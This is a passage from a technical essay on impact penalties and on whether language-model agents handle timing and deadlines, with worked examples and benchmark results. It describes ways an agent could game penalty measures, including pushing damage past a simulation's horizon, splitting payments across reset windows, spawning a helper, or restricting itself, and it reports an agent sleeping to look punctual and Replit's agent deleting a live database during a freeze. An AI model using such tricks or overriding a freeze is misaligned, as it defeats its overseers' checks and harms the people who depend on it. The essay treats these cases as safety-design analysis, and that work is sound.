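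That is easy to calculate but can be hard to use. In one world, Turner and colleagues' agent performed best with γ at about 0.996. It did worse with γ closer to 1, because the auxiliary goals took more experience to learn. Undiscounted reachability avoids this problem by weighting outcomes equally however far away they are. But it registers only irreversible changes, so it would not penalize an outage that ends after a week.

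### When the harm has become the default

Rollouts have a flaw that a better discount factor doesn't fix. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it wouldn't cancel the first one.

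Suppose the trip earns 10, closing the door costs 1 in time, and a broken vase costs 3:

| | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 |
| Inaction baseline | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The inaction baseline gives the right answer because the vase is whole in the world where the agent never left the house.

Krakovna has made the same point with a car. The agent accelerates, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to stop. A measure that counts all changes might penalise it for braking.

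Office agents can easily get into this position by scheduling work. Suppose that at step 1 the ledger agent schedules the migration for step 5, when it should be harmless. At step 3 the tax office postpones the filing to step 5. The agent could cancel the job, but the return will now be missed if the agent does nothing, so it incurs no penalty for letting the job run. This case is worse than the door because the agent also incurred no penalty when it scheduled the job, so it is never penalized for the missed return. The inaction baseline instead compares with a world where the job doesn't exist and the clerk files at step 5, which gives the agent a reason to cancel.

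*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that an agent could create a helper and then take only no-ops itself, which reduces the stepwise penalty to zero while leaving the helper free to do anything. A scheduled job is a simple version of such a helper. Krakovna replied that a rollout from the moment of creation includes whatever the helper does later. That works if the agent can predict the helper's effects when creating it, but it doesn't cover a job that becomes harmful only after someone moves a deadline.

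Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline for these reasons, and propose using the task reward to prevent the offsetting it can cause. An agent rewarded for every step in which the ledger is on the new server has no reason to move it back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting unsolved, and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the effects of the steps it took to get there.

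The inaction baseline still seems the better choice for deadlines. Unwanted offsetting can happen only when the agent can reverse its action, and a designer can often anticipate it because it involves the task itself. The stepwise baseline fails when circumstances change after the agent has started something, which is common in any organisation that moves its dates.

### An agent that limits itself to lower its penalty

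Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of an early paper on low-impact AI, has argued that the stepwise baseline also makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit what it can choose later. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, so any step toward or away from the red button counts as impact. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one, while a 46-step detour stays at least 7 squares away.

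Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a while. The red button is then hard to reach from anywhere, so walking past it hardly changes how soon the robot could get there. The robot incurs a single penalty for the block and takes the direct route. It never meant to go south, and it restricts itself only because the penalty depends on what it could do. An office agent might similarly suspend its own access to a tool for an hour before doing something that would otherwise have a high penalty.

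One reply was that an agent with an ordinary reward function is normally time-consistent, and that the problem arises because the formal model leaves out the block. If the state records whether the block is on, the agent is formally consistent. But the penalty then depends on whether the robot has restricted its own actions, which nobody wanted.

The trick works because AUP measures impact by what the agent could achieve if it did its best for another goal. It also works with the other two baselines, and Armstrong later concluded that the stepwise baseline isn't the cause. A penalty based only on facts about the world, such as whether the clerk has filed the return, would give the agent much less reason to restrict itself. This weakens the case against the stepwise baseline and strengthens the case for naming important outcomes directly.

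### When doing nothing misses the deadline

Every version of the ledger process so far has relied on the clerk to file the return. Suppose instead that the company makes the agent file it at step 4. Doing nothing then means missing the deadline. If the agent migrates at step 3, it can't file, but a rollout of no-ops doesn't file either, so the two worlds look almost the same.

We can calculate how much of the loss remains by using undiscounted reachability in the rollout formula. When the clerk files, the difference in reachability is 1 at every step of the rollout, so the weighted total is 1. When the agent has to file, the difference is 1 only at the first step, when an agent that hasn't migrated could still file, because after one more no-op the deadline has passed in both worlds. With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 0.01. The penalty for the same missed return is therefore a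 hundredth as large, only because the agent was responsible for filing it instead of the clerk.

The agent's task reward might cover the filing, in which case missing it is a task failure. But agents take on duties over time. If the current task is the migration and the filing is a standing job from last year, the reward and the penalty might both fail to account for it.

Driving poses the same difficulty. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. If the agent took over while the car was moving, the inaction baseline is no safer than the stepwise one. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road the default is always a crash, so an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Rollouts can also cause the opposite mistake, by penalising the agent repeatedly for steering to stay on the road.

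Krakovna and colleagues defend the no-op by arguing that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause what would have happened without it. This is convincing for a bystander, but much less so for an agent that has taken over someone's job, since the company stopped doing the work because the agent was there.

One alternative is to compare with a world in which the company never deployed the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives this no-agent world its own transition probabilities, separate from those for any action, with people carrying on as they otherwise would. In that world, a clerk still files the company's return. But the longer the agent has been at work, the harder it is to say what the company would be like without it.

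*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing each action like an insurance risk, comparing it with a safe default instead of inaction. The default serves the same purpose as the action but commits the agent to less, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The price is the risk of the action minus the risk of the default, with the same policy afterwards in both cases. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, so an operator can't choose a comparison that lowers the price of its own action.

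This handles deadlines fairly well. If an invoice is due today and nobody will approve a draft before midnight, paying is less risky than drafting. The difference is then negative, so Chen sets the penalty to zero and the agent can pay. Chen proves several properties of the method but leaves testing it to later work. Somebody also still has to choose a suitable default for every type of action.

### The same action at another time

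These baselines replace the action with nothing or with something milder. To find out how much harm comes from the timing, we could compare the action with the same action at another time. We constructed the measure below to show how this would work. It is not a published method.

At each decision, the agent simulates waiting j steps, taking the action and then doing nothing more until a fixed end. Call the resulting loss L(j), including any loss from being late. The timing penalty is:

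L(0) − min L(j)

This is the formula for timing harm, with simulated losses instead of real ones. In the original ledger process, a missed return has a loss of 1 and waiting adds no loss. At step 3, L(0) and L(1) are both 1 because the clerk can't file, and L(2) is 0 because the migration begins at step 5. The timing penalty is therefore 1 at step 3 and 0 at steps 0, 1, 2 and 5.

Relative reachability gave the harmless start at step 2 a higher penalty than the harmful one at step 3 because the migration is permanent. If we compare only the final states, the ledger is on the new server in both simulations, so the migration cancels out. A start at step 3 then loses one of the 24 states, the one in which the clerk has filed the tax return, and a start at step 2 loses none. The harmful start now gets the higher penalty without any special weight for the return. The designer can also raise λ freely,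 since a harmless start has no penalty at any λ.

The measure does not count harm that is the same at all times, such as a broken vase, so it has to supplement an ordinary impact penalty. It also gives no penalty to an agent that has just missed a cut-off.

The measure needs many more simulations than a baseline of no-ops. With hourly steps and an end 90 days away, simulating a single action from each of the 2,160 possible starting times to the end takes about 2.3 million steps, compared with 4,320 for an ordinary pair of rollouts. Daily steps reduce the total to about 4,100, but the agent then can't distinguish 4 p.m. from 8 p.m. A designer could test a few alternatives, such as tonight, tomorrow morning and next week. Those alternatives would have been enough for the payroll restart but not for a share sale eleven months too early.

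Chance events add noise to the comparison. If the agent simulates selling shares today and tomorrow, most of the difference may come from random price changes. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related case, where a person who walks through a room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. They suggest holding the random events fixed across the comparison, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. This comparison is simulated, so the agent could use the same random events for every starting time and average over many runs.

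### Pushing harm past the horizon

An agent can game the simulation's fixed end. Suppose an action causes damage 10 days later, whenever the agent takes it, so there is no timing harm. If the simulation stops after day 30, any start from day 21 onwards looks harmless because the damage comes after the simulation ends. The measure therefore wrongly assigns timing harm to acting today. An agent that follows it waits until day 21, and the damage arrives on day 31. If the end moves forward by a day each day, the agent always finds a better time three weeks away and never acts.

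Simulating the same number of days after each start removes this error, because the damage then appears in all of the simulations or in none. Each start should also have its own no-op run of the same length, so that events unrelated to the action cancel out. But the penalty still misses any effect that comes after the simulation ends, which Naiff and Goel name as a general weakness of rollouts with a fixed window. An agent under pressure to reduce its penalty could prefer methods whose damage takes longer to appear, or schedule a risky job for the day after the simulation ends. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just as the hopping robot that fell forward when time ran out was only collecting reward.

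An agent can also spread harm over several time windows. In Chen's scheme, the charge depends on the agent's total exposure within a window, so ten small payments incur the same charge as one large payment of the same total, but only if they all fall within one window. Suppose the charge is the square of the amount in thousands of dollars and the total resets at midnight. A payment of $10,000 incurs a charge of 100, while $5,000 before midnight and $5,000 after it incur 25 each, or 50 in total. The reset therefore acts as another cut-off. Chen's remedies include windows that roll forward continuously and rules that add up linked accounts.

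Discounting has no cutoff to exploit, but at 0.99 per hourly step, a permanent loss that begins in three weeks keeps only 0.6 percent of its weight, so delaying the harm works almost as well as pushing it past a cutoff. A designer could instead count as a loss anything the agent has set in motion that is unfinished when the simulation stops, such as a scheduled job or an open order. That would make it harder to avoid the penalty by delaying damage until after the simulation stops, but it would also penalise an agent for signing an ordinary twelve-month lease.

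## Whether language-model agents take the time into account

A language-model agent usually runs without an impact penalty, so whether it restarts the payroll server on Tuesday or Friday depends on what the model does with the date.

To choose well, the agent has to know the current time. If it last looked at the server at noon and the user writes again at four, it has to notice that its information is four hours old. If the company has a rule about restarts, it has to check whether the rule allows one now. If nobody has mentioned a rule, it has to work out for itself that payday is a bad time to restart. Researchers have mostly tested these four abilities separately, and have tested the last one least.

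### Knowing the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it gets the time from text, such as a date in the user's message or the output of a tool that reads the system clock. Most recent models check the time when they need to. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a clock tool and asked them how the user should spend the evening. Four of the models checked the clock in 157 of 168 conversations when the request left out the date, and in 30 of 168 when it included one. The fifth checked in one of 42 conversations without a date.

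Models are worse at judging how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text. GPT-5 typically guessed 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o 3.6 times, while two small open models tended to guess too low. The models' training data includes a great deal about how long such work takes people, but nothing in their input shows how fast the models themselves run.

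Newer agents with access to a clock do better, though unevenly. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told three agents to work on 222 tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Separately, they asked each agent to predict how long it would take if it could choose when to stop.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Forecasts that were too long |
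|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 63% |

The typical miss is the factor by which an agent's running time differed from the requested time, in either direction. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable ran 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times as long. In 14 of 158 runs with usable transcripts, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept, so some of its punctuality came from sleeping.

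Asked afterwards how long a run had taken, Sol was typically off by 7 percent. Without timestamps and similar clues in the record of the run, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, or 1.7 excluding the short quiz questions. So the agents seem to work out elapsed time from these clues.

The ledger process shows why forecasts of duration matter. A migration that starts at step 2 is safe only because it takes exactly two steps. An agent that expects the migration to take three steps will wait unnecessarily, while an agent that expects one might start at step 3 and still be working when the clerk needs the ledger. Most of the forecasts in the table erred on the cautious side, but about a third of Astra's and Fable's did not.

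### Noticing that time has passed

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TicToc, a dataset that tests whether agents notice that their information has aged. In each conversation, the agent looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the agent can answer either from the old result or by calling the tool again. The agent should make a new call for a share price it looked up three hours ago, but not for an airline's baggage rules it looked up three minutes ago.

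The dataset has 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly in 29 of them (e.g. regulations) and occasionally in 25 (e.g. hotel bookings), and it can change within seconds or minutes in the other 22 (e.g. stock markets). The researchers produced 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differ only in the time gap before the last question. The gaps are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock markets, and around three minutes, three days and three months for regulations.

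That makes 5,592 cases. At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should call the tool or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. A model's score is the average of how often it calls the tool when people want a call and how often it answers directly when people want a direct answer. A model that always calls the tool gets 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

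Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often in both kinds of case, but didn't get much better at distinguishing old information from new. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when about the same time had passed, which suggests that they estimate the age of information partly from the number of messages.

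When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and the rest gained at most 4 points, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't explain the low scores. Fewer than 4 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp, even though the models had been given that information.

Reminding the models to be aware of the elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt, with examples of when to call a tool, substantially improved OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Training worked better. The researchers trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they didn't. The training used 50 of the scenarios, and all five models improved greatly on the other 26. Even small models therefore seem able to learn this judgement. The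 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

TicToc measures reliance on stale information, not harm. An agent gets full credit for calling the tool again, whatever it does next. For example, it could recheck the load on a payroll server, see that it is 4 p.m. on a Friday, and restart the server anyway. A needless tool call, which takes about a second, also lowers a model's score as much as relying on an outdated price does.

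Time can also run out within a single conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at an ordinary pace, and the agents had no clock. Pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4 percent of 300 negotiations. When every message came with the seconds left, they reached a deal in 32 percent.

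The same model was able to negotiate, since it almost always reached a deal when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes. Missing information was only part of the problem. Telling the agents at every turn to act with urgency, without giving a number, worked better than the countdown. The model could hurry when told to, but often didn't when shown only the seconds left. The countdown's benefit also varied, and was statistically significant for only five of the ten model configurations.

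### Checking whether a window is open

Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, directly asked models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters whether it was too late to act. In one of the eight scenarios, a chemical spill requires a specialist team within 20 minutes, and the alert went out 25 minutes ago. In half of the scenarios, the window was still open. Three models answered everything correctly when the question was conversational, but their scores fell by 25, 37.5 and 62.5 points when a more structured prompt demanded a yes or a no.

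Eight scenarios are far too few to support Marín's conclusion that today's language models lack the architecture for this kind of reasoning. Each scenario is worth 12.5 points, so a fall of 25 points is a difference of two answers. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would get all eight right about once in 17 attempts. Marín also changed both the wording and the scoring, replacing a flexible reading of the answers with a strict one, so some models may have lost points for the form of their answers.

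Some of the study's numbers don't fit its design. Two models reportedly said yes to every scenario, which would be correct for the four open windows, but their accuracy is listed as 0 percent. Larger models also have little trouble with the arithmetic. When Su and colleagues asked simple questions about explicit dates, four of their five models got at least 69 of 70 right. The scenario study still supports the modest advice to test a model with several wordings before relying on it for deadlines.

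An agent has to find out when it can act, as well as do the time arithmetic. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 33 tasks with simulated web services that run on a virtual clock. Login tokens expire, services close for scheduled maintenance, and some services refuse requests that come too quickly. The best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8 percent of its runs. The score also depends on copying long codes exactly, so it doesn't show how many failures were due to timing.

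One of the tasks mainly tests whether the agent waits before trying a service again. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on it, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive retrying. Persistence helps with most tasks, so training that rewards finishing them could easily make agents worse at waiting until the right time to act.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents act at the right moment over a simulated week. For 80 steps, the agent goes about its ordinary activities while remembering errands such as taking medicine at 21:00. It sees the clock only if it asks. The best result was 65.1 percent, on a measure that penalizes both missed errands and actions at the wrong time. Agents reminded every 30 minutes to check for changes acted too often when nothing was due, and scored 57.8 percent.

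### Seeing a bad moment unprompted

No one tells the agent in the payroll case that there is a window to check. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, testing whether models give unprompted warnings. In one conversation, the user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then writes that they have arrived, at which point the model should remind them about the cello.

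With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 warned the user in 98 percent of the cases that called for it. In matched cases where the user had already dealt with the problem, or where it no longer applied, the model correctly stayed silent only 44 percent of the time. GPT-4o warned in 63 percent of the first group and correctly stayed silent in 83 percent of the second. Much of GPT-5.2's success may therefore come from a habit of warning people. Some of the conversations involve deadlines, but the researchers left out the cases where silence is right for these conversations because they would have sounded unnatural. The results therefore can't show whether a model that warned about a deadline had paid attention to the time.

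An agent with this habit would object to a restart on Tuesday as well as on Friday, and the administrators would soon stop reading its objections. The test is also easier than the payroll case in one respect, since the user has mentioned the important fact somewhere in the conversation, while payday is more likely to be in a shared calendar or an old email. In PM-Bench, some errands required the agent to check a source of information, such as an inbox, without being prompted. The best set-up completed only 15.8 percent of these errands. Similarly, an agent might be able to infer the payday from old logs, but it would first have to think of opening them.

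### Clocks that stand still

An action can be badly timed only if other things happen around the agent, and many test environments don't allow that. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online shop, the simulation moves forward only when the agent acts. This is fair to slow models, but it means an agent can't miss anything by thinking for too long. Every prompt in *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of administrative tasks in healthcare, gives the date as Wednesday 25 February 2026. The agent has to reason about deadlines and expired documents, and anyone can repeat the test later with the same result, but the test doesn't show what the agent would have done on a different day.

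Permission can depend on the time even when a benchmark's clock is fixed. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, where agents serve customers under a company's rules, a passenger may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, so the agent has to compare the booking time with the current time. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list τ-bench among the benchmarks that don't test whether something is still valid, which is reasonable if τ-bench never repeats the same request a day later.

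Some newer environments keep changing while the agent thinks. *Words to World* (2026) includes a simulated home in which agents have to schedule actions and check that they worked. Of the 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements on 10, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol did so on 8 each. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the models, but all three failed on at least a third of the tasks. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events, and its tasks differ in how quickly an action loses value when it comes early or late. An early forecast earns more credit than a late one, and a broker's task has a deadline a few hours after some event. Most of this tests for lateness, which is a task failure rather than a side effect. Bad timing could have a side effect only if the simulation included someone else who could be harmed by it.

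### Comparing databases before and after

Benchmarks for software agents often check for side effects by comparing databases. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, compares the apps' contents before and after the task. A run passes if the required changes were made and nothing else changed. *SentinelBench* (2026), whose agents monitor apps while a clock runs, similarly counts one of its tasks as complete if the agent declares it has finished and the database is in the correct state.

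A check that only compares the database before and after the task passes a correct change made at the wrong time. Suppose the task is to migrate the ledger, and the database records only which server the ledger is on. The record changes from "old" to "new" whether the agent starts at step 2 or step 3, so the check gives both runs the same result. If the timing of the migration causes a missed tax return, the database doesn't record it.

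Adding the tax return to the database isn't enough. In impact-penalty terms, the check uses the starting state as its baseline, together with a list of allowed changes. That baseline works in a world where nothing happens unless the agent does it. Once a clerk files the return at step 4, the check gets both runs wrong, while a comparison with a run in which the agent did nothing gets both right:

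| Migration starts at | Tax return at the end | Check that only the server has changed | Comparison with a run without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 2 | filed | fails | passes |
| step 3 | missing | passes | fails |

The agent that started at step 2 fails the first check because the filing is a change that its task didn't require. The agent that started at step 3 passes because it prevented that change. Designers could add the filing to the list of expected changes by hand, but they would then have to work out what everyone else in the simulation would do for every task.

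Two snapshots also miss whatever happens between them. *BizAgentBench* (2026) describes an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill and the payment system accepts it, but this immediately breaks the rule. If a customer pays in $50 an hour later, the final balance looks fine. *BizAgentBench* treats the minimum as a condition that has to hold throughout the work.

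ContractBench avoids the problem by checking a timestamped log of all the agent's requests. An agent that calls a service during its scheduled downtime fails even if it gets the right result later. The office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough* could easily have such a log, but somebody would still have to decide which times were bad for each task.

### Changing only the date

A more direct test would be to give an agent the same task on different dates and check whether its behaviour changes when it should. Su and colleagues come close to this. In their conversations, a user books an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, and the agent's notes include advice to fast beforehand. The user comes back later and asks how to plan the evening, with the same wording each time and only the date changed.

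On the day before the appointment, all 40 answers in the main comparison treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after the appointment, 17 of the 40 still did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 10 of 11 cases, Qwen3.5 in 5 of 8, Tencent's hy3 in 2 of 12, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 0 of 9.

All of these agents had checked the time, and most had interpreted it correctly. In a larger set of 346 answers given after the appointment, 120 still treated it as upcoming, although the model's reasoning had stated in 116 of them that the date was past. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the mistakes from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases, and an explicit note that the appointment had passed eliminated them. So an agent can correctly work out that a date has passed and still answer as if it hadn't. Agents can make a similar mistake when they act. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted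 a live database during a freeze that the user had announced.

The study also contains an accidental control. The right answer is the same 30 days and 120 days after the appointment, so the model should treat the appointment the same way at both times. When the message included the date, the model's treatment changed in 20 of 62 pairs, and 14 of those changes were for the worse. Some of this variation is chance, since only 35 of the 48 cases that the researchers repeated several times gave the same result every time.

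The study's conversations are synthetic, other language models did the grading, and the answers are only advice. A user who follows the bad advice wastes an evening preparing. The study shows that some models fail to adapt to a new date, but not whether they would hold back from a harmful action.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, also kept the text fixed and changed the elapsed time, but they trained the model for the task. The model, which had 3 billion parameters, had to choose an action from a list, for example whether to refresh stored data that expires after a certain time. With the elapsed time written in the prompt, the trained model chose correctly in 98.9 percent of cases. A version that received the time through an internal channel instead of the prompt reached 93 percent, but fell to 55 percent without the time and to 33 percent with a wrong time. This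 version chose correctly in only about half of cases on a type of problem missing from its training. Small models can therefore learn to act on the time, but may need examples of each kind of deadline. Siavoshian and colleagues add that ordinary code is more reliable for a simple expiry check.

For the payroll server, a full test would need two pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the agent gets the same request on Tuesday and on Friday, and payroll runs on Friday. The agent passes if it restarts the server on Tuesday and waits or asks on Friday. The second pair has the same server and dates, but the company ran payroll on Thursday, so the restart is harmless on both days. Here the agent passes if it goes ahead on both. The score is the average of the two pass rates.

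This average is hard to raise without using the calendar. Suppose an agent ignores the date and restarts the server with probability q each time. It passes the first pair with probability q(1 − q) and the second with probability q², so its expected score is:

½ · [q(1 − q) + q²] = q/2

An agent that always acts scores 50 percent, one that tosses a coin scores 25 percent, and one that always asks for permission scores 0. An agent that never restarts anything on a Friday passes the first pair and fails the second, so it also scores 50 percent. Only an agent that considers both the date and the payroll schedule can reliably score higher.

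The clock would have to run during the test. Otherwise, an agent that plans to restart the server at 8 p.m. would look the same as one that has refused. The designers would also need to run each task several times, since an agent whose behavior varies by chance will sometimes seem to respond to the date. They could put the payroll schedule in the request for half of the runs, and in an unmentioned file that the agent can open for the other half. If the agent does well only when the schedule is in the request, it can account for a schedule it is given but doesn't look for one by itself.

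## How an agent could infer a calendar it was never given

An agent can infer a schedule from what people have written about dates, or from when they have acted and held back in the past. Written sources are the better place to start, because a notice of a freeze from 24 to 31 December is useful before the 24th, while people's behaviour shows the freeze only after they have started following it.

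A company's finance staff might close the books at the end of every quarter. Everyone who works there knows not to change the accounting systems in the last week of the quarter, but nobody has told the agent.

### What written calendars leave out

Stock exchanges publish their hours and holidays well in advance. These schedules show when trading is possible but not when buyers are scarce, so an agent that relies on one has no reason to avoid a large order at 2 a.m. They can also go out of date. The main US exchanges closed on Thursday 9 January 2025, the national day of mourning for former President Jimmy Carter. They announced the closure only on 30 December, so a calendar downloaded in early December would have shown an ordinary trading day.

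Tax offices publish the deadlines that apply to everyone, but they can't list dates that depend on one person's transactions, such as the day a client has held shares for more than a year. They also move deadlines for some people. After the fires of January 2025, the IRS gave taxpayers in Los Angeles County until 15 October to file returns that most Americans had to file by 15 April.

Even the last week of the quarter falls on different dates at different companies. Walmart's financial year ends on 31 January, so its quarters close in January, April, July and October. An agent that assumed calendar quarters would take extra care with Walmart's accounting systems in the last week of December instead of the last week of January.

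Company policies and shared diaries are closer to the agent's situation, but people write them for colleagues who already know much of the context. A policy may forbid "major changes around year-end" without giving dates or defining whether a restart is major. People use a diary for things they think they might forget, so payroll staff may leave out payday. Some entries show only as "busy" to people outside the team, and a repeating entry can stay in the diary long after the practice has ended. In the company with the quarter-end rule, the agent might find only a note that finance is "closing" from the 24th, which helps if it knows what closing the books involves.

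### A week without deployments

Suppose a software team deploys new code twice per working day on average, then goes five working days without a deployment. The team may have started a deployment freeze, or the gap may be due to chance.

If deployments happen independently of each other and we expect m of them in some period, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ. Here m is 10, so a silent week without a freeze has a probability of about 0.0000454, or 1 in 22,000. During a complete freeze, silence is certain. If the agent gave a freeze a probability of 5 percent before it looked at the log, Bayes' theorem gives:

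P(freeze | silence) = 0.05 · 1 / (0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.0000454) ≈ 0.999

The agent can be this confident only because it has considered just two explanations. A fault in the logging software would look exactly the same. So would a week in which the whole team is away at a conference. Adding these explanations, with invented prior probabilities, changes the result a great deal:

| Explanations besides chance | Probability of a freeze |
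|---|---|
| freeze (5%) | 99.9% |
| freeze (5%), logging fault (2%) | 71% |
| freeze (5%), logging fault (2%), team away (3%) | 50% |

A second silent week would hardly change these figures, because a freeze, a fault and an absent team would all produce more silence. The agent needs evidence that distinguishes between them. It can check in a few seconds whether the same log still records the team's test runs. If it does, the logging works and somebody is at work, so the probability of a freeze goes back to about 99.9 percent.

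For a team that deploys once a week, m is 1 and a week has a 37 percent chance of being silent anyway. With only a freeze and chance to consider, the probability of a freeze is then:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.368) ≈ 0.125

The strength of the evidence depends on how many expected deployments are missing. Six missing deployments raise the probability of a freeze to 96 percent, but that takes three days for the busy team and six weeks for the slow one, by which time most freezes would be over. Even with the busy team, the agent has the least evidence at the start of a freeze, when it needs it most. Its estimate is the prior of 5 percent on the first morning and only 28 percent after a day without deployments.

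### Working hours from event logs

Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from the event logs in its software. López-Pintado and Dumas (2022), in *Business Process Simulation with Differentiated Resources*, use such logs to recover a weekly calendar for each worker. Their method starts with a list of tasks showing who did each one and when it started and ended. It divides every weekday into one-hour slots and assigns each start and end time to a slot, such as Monday from 9 to 10. It assumes nothing about the time in between, since a clerk who started a task at 11 and finished it at 3 may have gone to lunch.

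The next step removes slots that look like flukes. A slot's confidence is the share of a worker's start and end times, for one kind of task on that weekday, that fall within the slot. Suppose a clerk who approves invoices has 40 recorded start and end times for that task on Mondays, with 12 between 9 and 10 a.m. and one between 8 and 9 p.m. The morning slot has a confidence of 0.3 and the evening slot 0.025. If the threshold is 0.1, only the morning slot enters the calendar.

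The method then calculates support, which is the share of the worker's start and end times that the calendar covers. If support is too low, the method adds back the busiest rejected slots until support is high enough. It pools the records of workers who rarely appear in the log instead of giving each of them a calendar.

López-Pintado and Dumas tested the calendars indirectly. They used them to simulate each organisation's work and compared how long cases took in the simulation and in the log. Five of their ten logs were real, including records of insurance claims and loan applications. The error is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one histogram one would have to shift, and how far, to turn it into the other:

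| What the simulation assumes about workers | Mean error |
|---|---|
| each group shares a calendar and a speed | 9.45 |
| individual speeds, shared calendars | 10.22 |
| individual calendars, shared speeds | 8.40 |
| individual calendars and speeds, no groups | 4.63 |

The scale of the error differs between logs, so the averages are only a rough guide. The version in the last row had the lowest error in all ten logs. Individual calendars alone did better than shared ones in six logs, worse in three and equally well in one. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces case lengths, and a wrong calendar could still give the right lengths if another error cancelled it out.

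A later version, in López-Pintado and Dumas's *Business Process Simulation* (2024), gives each slot a probability instead of a yes or a no. One of their two estimates divides how often a person was at work in a slot by how often there was a task they could have done. If a clerk worked on 18 of the 20 Friday afternoons when an invoice was waiting, the slot gets 0.9. An afternoon with no invoices doesn't count against the clerk. The same principle applies to the silent week, because inactivity is evidence only when we would have expected activity.

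This time they learned the calendars from the first half of each log and tested them on the second. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no calendars reduced the error in case lengths by 16 percent, from 271.9 to 227.6, for a Dutch financial institution's 2017 loan applications, but by only 3 percent for its 2012 records. Yes-or-no calendars did better on a call centre's log, with an error of 0.04 against 1.34, but only by merging nearly all the workers into groups. An agent can't use a merged calendar to tell whether a particular engineer is on duty.

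Neither version would learn the quarter-end rule. The 2024 paper's definition of a calendar allows slots for quarters or single dates, but its learning algorithm goes through only the days of the week. Suppose a log covers 26 weeks, and somebody changes the accounting systems every Wednesday morning except in the two quarter-end weeks. The learned calendar gives a 24/26, or 92 percent, probability of a change on any Wednesday morning, including the last Wednesday of the quarter, when the true probability is zero.

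López-Pintado and Dumas also ran tests in which workers took holidays of one to eight weeks. Holidays in the half of the log used for learning mostly did little harm to accuracy. That is good for simulating ordinary weeks, but it also means a freeze of a week or two would barely change the inferred calendar. They say the method doesn't capture long breaks outside the weekly pattern.

To learn the rule, the method would need a slot for the last week of the quarter, which somebody would have to think of adding. It would also have to learn a calendar for each kind of action instead of each person, because finance staff work longer hours at the end of a quarter, and their personal calendars would make that look like a good time to get things done.

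### Behaviour that ought to have happened

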